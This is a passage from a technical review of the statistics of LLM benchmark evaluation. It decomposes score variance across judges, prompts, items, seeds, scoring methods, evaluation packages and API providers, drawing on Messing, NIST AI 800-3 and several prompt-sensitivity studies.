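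Messing's most detailed decomposition uses AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, which also funded the work. Four models (GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1) answered 36 requests in 12 hazard categories. Dropping three refusals left 141 answers, which served as the items. Three judges classified each answer as safe or unsafe under five wordings of their instructions and three temperatures, with eight repeats. This took 141 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 8 = 50,760 calls. About 94% of verdicts were "safe", so most of the variance came from the few borderline answers.

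| Source | Share of the variance of the average |
|---|---|
| Judge | 43.8% |
| Item, within hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge | 16.7% |
| Prompt-by-judge | 12.4% |
| All others, including prompt and temperature | 6.3% |

An earlier version of the paper attributed about 44% of the variance to the item-by-judge interaction, 28% to noise and 18% to items. Those shares are for a single verdict and leave out the average differences between judges. Averaging over all the verdicts divides the item component by 141, the item-by-judge component by 423 and the noise by 50,760, so items contribute more variance to the overall average than the interaction does, and noise contributes almost none. Both sets of shares can be correct, but the reported score is the overall average, so the second set describes its error.

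Whether to include the judge component also depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Messing's interval allows for generalising to new judges, even though judges are fixed in the model, so it is too wide for a claim about these three judges. For that claim, the judge component's 43.8% is excluded and the standard error falls by about a quarter.

Messing then projected the standard error of 360 designs. The baseline was the common practice of one prompt, one judge and no repeats. Three prompts and three judges lowered the standard error by 49% at 9 times the cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cost 120 times as much as the baseline and lowered the standard error by only a further 5%. Using fewer items and more judges lowered it by 9% with no increase in budget.

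We can roughly reproduce the first two figures from the four largest shares. Moving from five prompts to one multiplies the prompt-by-judge term by 5, and moving from three judges to one multiplies every judge term by 3:

| Source | 1 prompt, 1 judge | 3 prompts, 3 judges | 5 prompts, 3 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 131.4 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Item | 20.8 | 20.8 | 20.8 |
| Item-by-judge | 50.1 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
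| Prompt-by-judge | 186.0 | 20.7 | 12.4 |
| Total | 388.3 | 102.0 | 93.7 |

The standard error is proportional to the square root of the total, so it falls by 49% in the first step and by 4% in the second.

The table also shows why fixing the prompt would be risky here. The prompt-by-judge interaction is the largest source of error in the one-prompt, one-judge design, at nearly half the total. An evaluator who looked only at the main effect of prompt wording, which was less than 0.5%, might miss this and use a single wording. The main effect is small because wording changes individual judges' scores in different directions, so the average over three judges barely moves. An evaluator who can afford only three times the baseline cost should add judges, which lowers the standard error by 39% on these figures, compared with 17% for adding prompts. An unlimited supply of new items would lower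 it by only about 10%.

### A fixed budget on multiple-choice questions

The variance components are very different for multiple-choice questions, which have an answer key and need no judge. Messing ran three models on 200 MMLU questions with four prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. Differences between questions accounted for 80% of the variance of the average, and the interaction between question and model accounted for 10.5%. The prompt terms together accounted for 2.7%, and average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four prompts.

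The prompt share is only 2.7% because Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter. Many responses to that prompt were cut off before they gave an answer, and counting those as wrong would raise the share to 70%. The exclusion was reasonable, because the prompt broke the rule that all prompts must ask for the same answer format. Still, one template determined whether prompts looked negligible or dominant, and an evaluator who used only that template could not have noticed its effect.

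Messing then compared three ways to spend the same number of calls:

- The naive plan uses one prompt and asks each question three times.
- The standard plan uses one prompt and asks as many different questions as possible.
- The guided plan starts with a 30-question pilot and uses a decision study to choose between more questions, more prompts and more repeats.

The naive plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times the guided plan's, because the naive plan used two-thirds of its calls on repeats that added little information. The standard plan kept improving until it ran out of questions. The guided plan then moved on to other prompts, and at larger budgets its error was about half the standard plan's. The guided plan's 95% intervals contained the true value at least 97% of the time, compared with 91% and 93% for the naive plan at the two smallest budgets.

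Using more prompts could halve the error, even though prompts account for so little of the variance, because the target was accuracy on this pool of 200 questions. A plan that includes all of them has no error from sampling questions, so the prompt is the main thing left to average over. If the target were accuracy on similar questions in general, the sampling of questions would remain the main source of error, and extra prompts would hardly help.

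### Why the shares change in a logistic model

The shares so far come from linear models, which treat a verdict as 0 or 1 and add up effects in percentage points. A logistic model adds up effects on the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a "safe" verdict or a right answer. In the earlier analysis of the safety data, changing the model had a dramatic effect:

| Source | Linear | Logistic |
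|---|---|---|
| Item-by-judge | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Noise | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Item, within hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |

One reason is that log-odds stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while going from 94% to 99% adds 1.8. The average safe rate is 94%, so small percentage-point differences between judges become large differences in log-odds.

The other reason is that a logistic model fixes the noise variance at π²/3, about 3.3, and scales everything else relative to it. If 3.3 is 1.8% of the total, the item-by-judge component is about 159, a standard deviation of 12.6. A shift of one standard deviation multiplies the odds by roughly 300,000. This means each judge gave nearly the same verdict each time it rated the same answer, but the judges disagreed about which answers were unsafe.

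The MMLU results changed much less, with the prompt terms rising from 2.7% to 6.1%. MMLU accuracies were around 85%, where the stretching is milder.

A decision study for an average safe rate should use the linear components, because the average is in percentage points and each component can be divided by the number of levels. The logistic model is useful for checking whether the same sources of variance remain the largest. Messing's simulations of how well the method tolerates violated assumptions did not cover rates above 90%, where the safety data lie.

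### What a small pilot can predict

A decision study saves money only if a small pilot can estimate the variance components well enough. Messing recommends a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompts, two judges and three repeats, which takes 540 calls. To test small pilots, Messing used a larger experiment in which three judges assessed the political ideology of 150 answers, with five prompts, three temperatures and eight repeats. In one version the judges rated answers from 1 to 5, and in the other they picked the more conservative of two answers. Each version took 54,000 calls.

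| Source, as a share of the variance of one verdict | Ratings: pilot | Ratings: full | Pairs: pilot | Pairs: full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item, within category | 75.1% | 72.4% | 8.1% | 13.1% |
| Item-by-judge | 11.3% | 12.8% | 28.7% | 29.7% |
| Noise | 8.5% | 9.1% | 36.6% | 31.4% |
| Judge | 2.5% | 1.7% | 21.0% | 20.7% |
| Item-by-prompt | 2.5% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

The pilot, with 30 items and three prompts, ranked the main variance components correctly for both formats, for about $16 instead of $75. Its forecast of the full design's variance was within 5.8% for pairs but 25.5% too low for ratings. The ratings forecast is good enough for deciding whether to add items or judges, but it would make the error bars about 14% too narrow. The test was also fairly easy, because Messing took the pilot from the full experiment's data, with the same three judges.

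The results also show that a pilot with one scoring format is a poor guide to the variance components under another. Items are the largest source of variance when judges give ratings, but judge disagreement makes up about half of the variance when judges choose between two answers. The three judges picked the first answer at very different rates, from 5–15% for Claude Haiku to 55–71% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Messing calls their average a combination of "three incompatible answers", which a wider interval would not fix.

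Reusing components from a different model is even less accurate. In simulations with one low-noise and one high-noise model, forecasts made from the wrong model's components were off by 55% to 154%, but they led to the wrong design change only 9% to 13% of the time. When two changes are about equally useful, choosing between them based on a pilot can be little better than chance, but the choice then matters less.

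### Precision and correctness

Variance components measure consistency. If every judge is too lenient in the same way, their scores will agree closely but be too high, so an evaluator needs human labels or known answers to check whether the average is accurate.

Messing checked this with an audit of propaganda. Nine people and three LLM judges classified 50 responses to questions about state institutions, the judges under 45 configurations of prompt, judge and temperature. Single configurations agreed with the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, while the verdict averaged over judges and temperatures agreed 80.2% of the time. The averaged verdict beat 73% of randomly chosen single configurations, so about one in four did at least as well.

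Accuracy was lower for responses whose verdicts varied more across configurations. Messing sorted the responses into thirds by how much their verdicts varied, and accuracy was 100% in the most stable third, 78.6% in the middle third and 54.6% in the least stable. These percentages are rough because each third has only about 17 responses, but an evaluator could use the variation to choose which items to send to human reviewers.

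On Chatbot Arena, averaging over prompts and judges raised agreement with individual human votes from 67.0% to 72.5% for ratings, but only from 68.3% to 69.6% for pairwise choices.

### Decompositions with fewer sources

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) applies a logistic-type mixed model to results from 22 AI models. The report, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. In the MMLU experiment above, the guided plan halved the error in benchmark accuracy.

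The model splits the variance into a between-question part and a within-question part, which is inconsistency when a model answers the same question again. Two extreme cases show the difference. A model could score 83% by always getting 83% of the questions right and always getting the rest wrong, or by having an 83% chance on every question. The variance of a single answer is 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.14 in both cases, but it is all between questions in the first and all within questions in the second. For generalized accuracy with N questions and R repeats, the variance of the average is

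between/N + within/(NR)

Repeating questions does not improve precision if all the variance is between questions. If all the variance is instead between repeats of the same question, asking 100 questions twice is as precise as asking 200 questions once. When the goal is to estimate accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, the between-question term drops out of the error variance because those questions are fixed.

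The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, compares two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which the models averaged about 83%. The models answered each question about reading small tables more consistently than each question about logical fallacies, but their accuracy varied more between the table questions. The summary also warns that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

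As Messing points out in a comparison of methods, this approach has no separate components for prompts or temperatures, and no decision study for trading them off. If an evaluator runs all 22 models with one template, any shift the template causes is included in every score, and neither type of interval accounts for it.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) estimates variance components from existing leaderboard results instead of running an experiment. It uses the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. The study labels each score with four variables: the model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the model, and the type of deployment or tuning. Its mixed-effects model treats all four as random and includes their interactions, except the four-way interaction, which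 is left in the residual.

The benchmark accounted for by far the most variance. The contributor came next with about 9%, ahead of architecture and deployment. "Contributor" covers differences in training and documentation as well as the source of the submission. A leaderboard should detect better training, so the 9% doesn't measure how much contributors distort the ranking.

The data also have gaps that a designed experiment would avoid. Most combinations of architecture, contributor and deployment never occur, so Hardy and colleagues treat the higher-order interactions as descriptive and rely on the ranking of the main components, which was stable across several checks. Many entries are modified copies of a few base models, so they are not independent. The decomposition has no component for prompts, judges or temperature, so an evaluator can't use it to decide whether to fix them.

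Its findings on model size show more generally that an average can hide large differences between settings. Bigger models scored higher, but the benefit of size varied so much between settings that the average slope of score on model size had a reliability of only 0.53. At that reliability, the variance of the slope across settings is almost as large as the square of the average slope. The reliability rose to 0.97 when Hardy and colleagues replaced raw scores with an estimate of general ability.

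### A variance estimated from three judges

An experiment with 50,760 verdicts sounds large, but it contains only three judges. For the judge component, that makes it a sample of three. The table gives the uncertainty in a variance estimated from a few randomly chosen, normally distributed levels, with no other noise:

| Levels tested | 95% interval for the true variance, as a multiple of the estimate | Multiplier to use instead of 1.96 |
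|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 to 39.5 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 | 2.26 |
| 30 | 0.63 to 1.8 | 2.05 |

With three judges, the true variance could be a quarter of the estimate or almost 40 times as large. More items and repeats don't help, because they only measure the same three judges more precisely. The last column gives the number of standard errors on each side of a 95% interval when nearly all the error comes from that one variable. Messing's formula always uses 1.96. When judges are the main source of error, this makes the interval too narrow for a claim about judges in general, though too wide for a claim about the three judges tested.

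Messing recommends at least three prompts because, in simulations with three or more, the average bias of the prompt component was below 4%. But an estimate with little average bias can still be far off in a single pilot, as the table shows. The judge component is also biased, because Messing divides the squared differences between judges by the number of judges, M, whereas an estimate for a wider population of judges would divide by M − 1. With three judges, the component is a third too small on average. Correcting it would raise the judges' share in the safety study from 44% to about 54%.

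Messing also repeated the safety analysis leaving out one judge at a time, and the three judge-related terms still made up between 68% and 83% of the variance. This rules out a single odd judge as the cause of their large share. It can't show what a fourth judge would do, particularly since evaluators pick judges for price and reputation rather than at random.

A variance component estimated at zero deserves the most suspicion. In the ideology ratings, the prompt component rounded to 0.000, but its 95% interval went up to 0.018. The item component was 0.880, which contributes 0.880/150 = 0.006 to the variance of an average over 150 items. If the prompt component were at the top of its interval, using one prompt would add 0.018 to that variance, three times as much as the items. An evaluator who wants to fix the prompt should therefore use the upper end of the interval in the decision-study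 formula, not the estimate. With three judges, the data put almost no upper limit on the judge component, so reporting each judge's score separately and limiting the claim to those judges is more informative.

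## Evidence on prompts, scoring, sampling and software

A pilot can only estimate variance for the variables it includes. Published experiments on question-answering and coding benchmarks can help evaluators choose those variables. Most of the models tested are now one to three years old, so the effect sizes may differ for newer models. But some of the largest effects have causes that depend little on the model, such as answers being cut off or the harness failing to recognise correct answers.

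### Wording, worked examples and option labels

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) reported an early full factorial experiment on prompts in *Mind the instructions*. Their task was ANLI, where a model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They tested LLaMA and Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, at four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Combining these with eight choices about the prompt and its processing gave 1,536 set-ups, each run on the same 600 items. Across the set-ups, the larger models' scores ranged from below chance to 67%.

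The instruction template had the largest main effect and many interactions. The number of worked examples had a small effect and few interactions. The sizes of these two effects are hard to compare because the team first tried 15 templates, then compared the two best with the two worst, which was bound to give a large effect. For worked examples, they only compared using two with using five. The finding about interactions is more reliable, because two templates with similar accuracy also interacted strongly with the other variables.

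The experiment also included calibration, which corrects a model's answer probabilities using its response to a prompt with no content. Calibration lowered average accuracy for all but the smallest models, and it had eight significant interactions. But the best results for the 7-billion-parameter models came from using it with particular instructions and with examples from a different task. An evaluator who dropped calibration because of its average effect would have missed these results.

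*DOVE*, by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, used far more prompts. It combined 13 phrasings, 6 kinds of option label (such as letters or Roman numerals), 7 separators between options, 6 option orders and 2 settings for the number of worked examples, which makes 6,552 prompts per question. It applied these to 7,800 questions from 78 datasets, using Llama, OLMo and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The computing would have cost more than $25,000 on a commercial cloud.

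Changing the phrasing moved Mistral's accuracy by 8 points, averaged over everything else. The best choice sometimes depended on the model. For example, Greek letters were the best option labels for OLMo but only the third best for Mistral, so using the same labels for both favours one of them.

OLMo scored between 1% and 99% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, depending on the prompt. Two things probably inflate that range. One of the option orders puts the correct answer first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% there and close to zero when the answer is elsewhere. A range also widens as more prompts are tried, so ranges from experiments with different numbers of prompts are not comparable. If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst averages about 3.3 standard deviations for 12 prompts and about 7.5 for 6,552.

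Adding worked examples made scores less sensitive to the rest of the prompt, but scores in the team's comparison still varied by more than 20 points on every dataset.

Habba and colleagues also simulated a search for the best prompt on a limited budget. Choosing the level of each variable with the best average score worked better than choosing the best complete prompt seen so far, a method that became reliable only after tens of millions of answers. Main effects can therefore be enough to find a strong prompt, presumably because each average is much less noisy than any single score, but predicting a particular prompt's score is harder.

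### Format, persona and urgency together

Prompts in real software often combine several instructions. Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues (2026), in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation*, tested such combinations on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python problems with hidden tests that decide whether the code works. They crossed three output formats, three personas and three levels of urgency, the highest of which described a production outage and a job at risk. Each of five OpenAI models answered every problem once under all 27 combinations. These are the average scores for four of the models:

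| Variable and levels | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format: none / JSON / XML | 78.1 / 75.4 / 82.0 | 83.6 / 81.0 / 86.0 | 87.6 / 88.6 / 88.2 | 89.2 / 88.2 / 89.1 |
| Persona: none / developer / senior developer | 79.5 / 78.3 / 77.8 | 83.6 / 83.1 / 83.9 | 87.9 / 88.1 / 88.3 | 89.3 / 88.6 / 88.6 |
| Urgency: none / moderate / extreme | 76.6 / 78.7 / 80.2 | 80.8 / 86.2 / 83.5 | 87.7 / 87.5 / 89.1 | 88.7 / 88.7 / 89.1 |

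Persona made little difference on average. Format and urgency mattered for the GPT-4o models and much less for the newer GPT-4.1 models.

The averages and the one-at-a-time results can disagree, as they do for GPT-4o-mini. It solved 73.8% of the problems with no extra instructions and 79.3% when it had to answer in JSON, a gain of 5.5 points. But averaged over all personas and levels of urgency, requiring JSON lowered its score by 2.7 points.

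To measure such departures, the team added up the separate effects of a format, a persona and a level of urgency, each tested alone, and subtracted this prediction from the actual score. If Y₀ is the baseline score, Y_f, Y_p and Y_u are the scores with one instruction each, and Y_fpu is the score with all three, the result is

I = Y_fpu − Y_f − Y_p − Y_u + 2Y₀

They call it a three-way interaction, but it also includes pairwise interactions. It is the error an evaluator would make by predicting the combined result from tests of one change at a time. The average error was −7.6 points for GPT-4o-mini and −4.2 for GPT-4o, compared with +1.7 for GPT-4.1-mini and +1.3 for GPT-4.1. In the worst case, GPT-4o-mini with JSON, a senior persona and moderate urgency, the predicted score was 85.4% and the actual score was 73.2%.

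The team calls this "super-additive degradation", which overstates the drop, because 73.2% is only one problem below the 73.8% baseline. Six of GPT-4o-mini's eight triple combinations beat the baseline, and none of GPT-4o's fell below it. Instructions that helped separately mostly stopped helping when combined.

GPT-4o-mini's eight negative results out of eight are also weaker evidence than they appear, because all eight use the same baseline run and the formula counts it twice. If GPT-4o had solved four more problems in its one baseline run, its average interaction would have vanished. Repeating the baseline a few times would have been an inexpensive check. The strongest reported significance test for GPT-4o-mini compares its best single instruction with its worst triple combination, and picking the two extremes makes a small p-value more likely. Comparing JSON alone with the same triple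 combination gave p = 0.076.

The fifth model, o3-mini, scored 59.8% at baseline and about 88% on average when it had to use JSON or XML. Jadhav and colleagues suggest that a fixed format helps because of the model's hidden reasoning. It seems at least as likely that the scorer failed to extract code from free-form replies, since a format instruction shouldn't improve a model's programming that much.

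### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

That kind of failure is the subject of a wider dispute. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that most reported prompt sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. They scored five of the benchmarks both conventionally and with a judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the question, the reference answer and the model's reply. The conventional method was probability scoring for multiple-choice questions, word overlap for questions about stories (NarrativeQA), and a program that extracts and simplifies the answer for maths problems (MATH). The sixth benchmark, SimpleQA, is a set of short factual questions with no conventional scorer, so they used only the judge.

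Gemma-2, with 9 billion parameters, shows the largest contrast. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its accuracy under probability scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points with the judge. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't be more than about 2.5 points apart, so this is probably a slip for 1.7.)

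Rankings became more stable too. This table gives the average correlation between the rankings of four models under different templates, where 1 means that every template gives the same order:

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On NarrativeQA, with a different set of four models, the correlation rose from 0.59 to 0.87. On MATH, with all seven models, it was 0.96 with either scoring method, which shows that a well-written program can do as well as a judge. Model age doesn't explain the improvement, since using the judge cut the standard deviation for the older Llama-2-7B from 14.1 points to 1.8.

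This is good evidence that scoring can make wording appear to have a very large effect. It fits Messing's finding that a single template with cut-off answers could make prompts look like the main source of variance. But the experiment doesn't settle the dispute, for several reasons.

On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the team switched from option probabilities to generated text at the same time as it switched to the judge. Probability scoring doesn't use a written answer, so it can't reject a correct one for its phrasing. A model may also be less consistent on one type of output than the other. Scoring the same generated text with both a strict parser and a judge would separate the effect of the judge from the effect of switching to generated text. NarrativeQA and MATH come closest to that comparison, and only NarrativeQA showed a clear gain.

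The remaining variation can still be large enough to matter. With the judge, Llama 3.1's scores on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 1.0 point, which typically means a gap of about 3 points between the best and worst of 12 templates. That is too much variation to support conclusions from a 2-point margin. A correlation of 0.50 on GPQA Diamond also allows many reversals in rank. The paper's headline figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models, and adding clearly stronger models makes any ranking look more stable.

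The human check is evidence against the paper's broader claim that wording barely affects correctness. Three students marked Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Their marks agreed well with the judge's overall, but their verdict was the same across all 12 templates for only 52% of the GPQA questions, 66% of the NarrativeQA questions and 88% of the SimpleQA questions. On the rest, Gemma-2 was right with some templates and wrong with others. These gains and losses largely cancel in the average, as they do in the churn that Singh measured, but they matter to anyone who analyses individual items.

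Other experiments found that results still depended on the prompt when scoring was more forgiving. In *DOVE*, Habba and colleagues counted the option closest in meaning to the model's reply as its answer. In *SafetyRepro*, the parser found an answer in at least 95% of replies in every generated-text configuration of TruthfulQA and BBQ, yet the order of the models still reversed. Both experiments varied the worked examples, and *DOVE* also varied the order of the options. Hua and colleagues did not isolate either factor. The evidence suggests that rigid scoring explains many of the swings of tens of points that researchers had attributed to wording, but that effects of a few points, and effects of other parts of the prompt, remain.

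The research organisation Epoch AI later found a similar result when it ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond with several prompts and temperatures. Its article *Why benchmarking is hard* reports averages from 74% to 80%, with no significant differences. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a single score near 77% has a standard error of about 3 points, and this result can't show that the settings have a negligible effect. Common harnesses differ in these settings. For example, the default temperature is 0 in EleutherAI's harness, 0.5 in OpenAI's simple-evals and 1.0 in the scripts that OpenAI released with gpt-oss.

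### Option order and dataset version

*Evaluation is All You Need* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines settings that evaluators often don't record. The team tested 20 open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including four that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its larger R1 model. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American maths competition with 30 problems a year. In most experiments, each model answered every question 64 times, and the team averaged the results.

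Option order had the largest effects. The study's default set-up for GPQA always put the correct answer first and labelled it A, as some open-source harnesses do. Keeping it first but giving it a different letter changed scores by 5 to 16 points, depending on the model. Keeping the letters in order but moving the correct answer to another position changed scores by 1 to 12 points. With 198 questions and 64 responses to each, sampling noise is too small to explain most of these changes.

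Always placing the correct answer at A is therefore a poor choice, even though it treats every model the same, because it rewards a preference for the first option that is stronger in some models than in others. The four DeepSeek models scored 2 to 7 points higher in this set-up than in DeepSeek's own published results, although other settings may also have differed. Randomizing the position of the correct answer removes the advantage of preferring the first option.

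The AIME datasets exist in several versions. One describes the diagrams in drawing code, and others omit some or all of them. Changing the version moved scores by 0.3 to 3.9 points, and models usually did better with the full descriptions. A dataset's name does not fully identify what was tested, since two evaluators can both report "AIME 2025" and give models different information.

### Seeds and repeated runs

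With only 30 problems, one run of AIME is a very noisy measurement. Zhu and colleagues published all 64 runs for the four DeepSeek models, and separately tested 16 fixed seeds, asking each question 16 times with the same seed. The scores for AIME 2024, in percent, were:

| Model size | Average of 64 runs | Lowest and highest single run | Lowest and highest fixed-seed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.2 | 20.0–43.3 | 18.3–36.7 |
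| 7 billion | 54.4 | 36.7–70.0 | 41.7–65.0 |
| 14 billion | 69.2 | 56.7–80.0 | 58.1–76.2 |
| 32 billion | 71.8 | 60.0–83.3 | 66.7–75.0 |

With a lucky seed the 7-billion-parameter model scored 65.0%, which is more than the 14-billion-parameter model managed with an unlucky one.

The team concludes that results are highly sensitive to the seed. That is true of a single run, but no seed is better than another in any useful sense. For the two smaller models, the runs behind the team's estimates had standard deviations of about 6 points. With that much variation, 16 random draws would typically span 21 to 23 points, and the observed ranges were 18 and 23. Fixing the seed lets an evaluator repeat one of these draws exactly, but doesn't bring the result any closer to the average. Sixteen repeats with the same seed hardly improve the estimates for the smaller models, because most of the repeats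 are copies. Sixteen repeats with different seeds take no more compute and average out the noise.

The larger models behaved differently. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the average was still changing between the eighth and sixteenth repeat in 44 of 48 cases, even with the same seed. The likely cause is rounding, which can vary because the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers can depend on what else it is computing. A tiny difference may change one token and then everything after it, so recording the seed doesn't guarantee that a rerun will give the same answer.

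How many runs are enough depends on the benchmark and the model. For a 90% confidence interval of ±1 point, the team's formula is

N ≥ (1.645 s)²

where s is the standard deviation of a single run, in points. The four models needed between 69 and 116 runs on AIME but only 14 to 28 on GPQA Diamond, which has more questions. This interval covers accuracy on those particular questions, not on similar maths problems in general.

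### Parallel processing and numerical precision

Large models often don't fit on one graphics processor, so tensor parallelism splits each calculation across several, which can change the rounding. Moving from one processor to two changed scores by at most 2.2 points in the 16 models of up to 14 billion parameters. Placing the instruction before the question instead of after it changed AIME scores by at most 3.0 points.

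Zhu and colleagues treat many of these changes as real because they exceed a baseline, the difference between two repeats of the same configuration. But their baseline looks too small. Scores from single AIME runs have standard deviations of 5 to 6.5 points, so two independent averages of 64 runs should typically differ by about a point and match to the first decimal place only about 4% of the time. They matched in 33 of 40 cases, possibly because the repeats reused the same random draws.

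The team's later estimates support the larger figure. When the team repeated the evaluation to calculate how many runs it needed, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on AIME 2025, compared with 56.6% earlier. That 2.7-point difference is bigger than any effect of parallelism in the study. It also casts doubt on the largest effect of dataset version, 3.9 points, which the team measured against the same 56.6% score.

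If chance alone produces a standard deviation of about one point, roughly 5% of comparisons should exceed 2 points:

| Variable (AIME only) | Comparisons above 2 points |
|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | 1 of 32 |
| Instruction position | 3 of 40 |
| Dataset version | 11 of 40 |

The experiment gives good evidence of an effect only for the dataset version. Parallelism and instruction position may well matter a little, but 64 runs of 30 problems are too few to distinguish a small effect from noise.

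*SafetyRepro* found that numerical precision usually had little effect on scores but occasionally had a large one. It compared three models stored with 4 bits per number with the same models at 16 bits, in 54 matched configurations. The median change was 1.7 points, and the order of the models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons. The largest change was 20.7 points, on XSTest, where Yi-1.5-9B scored 70.5% at 4 bits and 49.8% at 16 bits. The second largest, 18.0 points, was also for Yi, with the same minimal template and probability scoring. An evaluator who checked only the median, or only the other two models, would have concluded that precision hardly matters.

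### Evaluation packages

Even identical settings can produce different scores in different software. *SafetyRepro* ran Qwen2.5-7B through three packages, each time with 300 items, temperature 0, no worked examples and the same seed:

| Benchmark | EleutherAI's harness | HELM | Inspect AI | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | not available | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

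The packages scored different things. On TruthfulQA, EleutherAI's harness compares the probabilities of the full answer texts. HELM combines the question with each answer and ranks the results. Inspect AI, from the UK AI Security Institute, shows lettered options and compares the probabilities of the letters. The prompts also differed, and the packages may have drawn different items, but with 300 items, sampling alone would rarely produce gaps this large.

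No package gave consistently higher scores. HELM gave the lower score of the two on TruthfulQA and the higher one on BBQ, so a constant correction can't convert one package's scores into another's. Using one package for all models makes the results repeatable, but the ranking may still depend on which package is chosen, and testing a single model can't show whether it does.

Bugs within a package are another unrecorded variable. The harness behind *SafetyRepro*'s main grid originally cut off the end of long prompts, which could remove the test question when there were several worked examples. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed the average score by less than 2 points at each number of examples, but one configuration's score changed by 50.6 points. The corrected harness cuts from the start instead, so a prompt meant to have five examples may contain fewer. Reading a few complete prompts,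 exactly as the model receives them, takes little effort and can catch such errors.

### API providers

Evaluators often access open-weight models through the API of a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers. Epoch AI ran several such models on GPQA Diamond through different providers, keeping everything else constant, and averaged four runs. It concluded that the provider was the largest source of variation in evaluation results, especially for newer models. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports from Epoch AI's chart that the open-weight model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% with the best providers and below 40% with the worst.

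These gaps mostly reflect failures in sending requests and returning answers. Some providers refused requests that came too quickly, returned empty or cut-off replies, or enforced a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. One didn't receive the setting for reasoning effort, so gpt-oss scored the same at all three levels. Epoch AI retried each failed request up to three times and then marked it wrong, a rule it doesn't use for its regular benchmark results. The 40-point gap is therefore closer to a worst case for a careless evaluator than to the difference between careful evaluators.

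Discarding the failures can create a new bias. Harder questions tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to hit a length limit, so the remaining items may be easier than the full set. It is better to rerun the missing items and report how many failed.

Results also depend on how the evaluator accesses a provider. Fireworks was among the best providers of GLM-4.6 through its own API, but Epoch AI received refusals and cut-off replies from it through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies. The model developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, between its own API and the standard interface that most providers copy from OpenAI.

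### Observed ranges

The ranges in this table come from different numbers of levels and different amounts of averaging, so they show what happened in particular experiments and don't rank the variables by importance.

| Variable | Observed range | Models tested | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt set-up | Up to 40 points | LLaMA and Alpaca, 7–65 billion parameters | Weber and colleagues, 2023 |
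| Phrasing, averaged over other variables | 8 points | Mistral 7B | Habba and colleagues, 2025 |
| Template, with probability scoring | 25% to 90% | Gemma-2 9B | Hua and colleagues, 2025 |
| Template, with a judge | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.0 points | Seven models, including GPT-4o-mini | Hua and colleagues, 2025 |
| Output format, on average | 6.6 points; 1.0 point | GPT-4o-mini; GPT-4.1 | Jadhav and colleagues, 2026 |
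| Urgency, on average | 5.4 points; 0.4 points | GPT-4o; GPT-4.1 | Jadhav and colleagues, 2026 |
| Persona, on average | Less than 2 points | Four GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models | Jadhav and colleagues, 2026 |
| Letter on the correct option | 5 to 16 points | 20 reasoning models, 1.5–32 billion parameters | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Position of the correct option | 1 to 12 points | Same 20 models | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 |
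| Dataset version | 0.3 to 3.9 points | Same 20 models | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Instruction before or after the question | 0 to 3.0 points | Same 20 models | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 |
| Fixed seed, on 30 problems | 8 to 23 points | Four DeepSeek models | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 |
| One or two processors | 0 to 2.2 points | 16 models, 1.5–14 billion parameters | Zhu and colleagues, 2025 |
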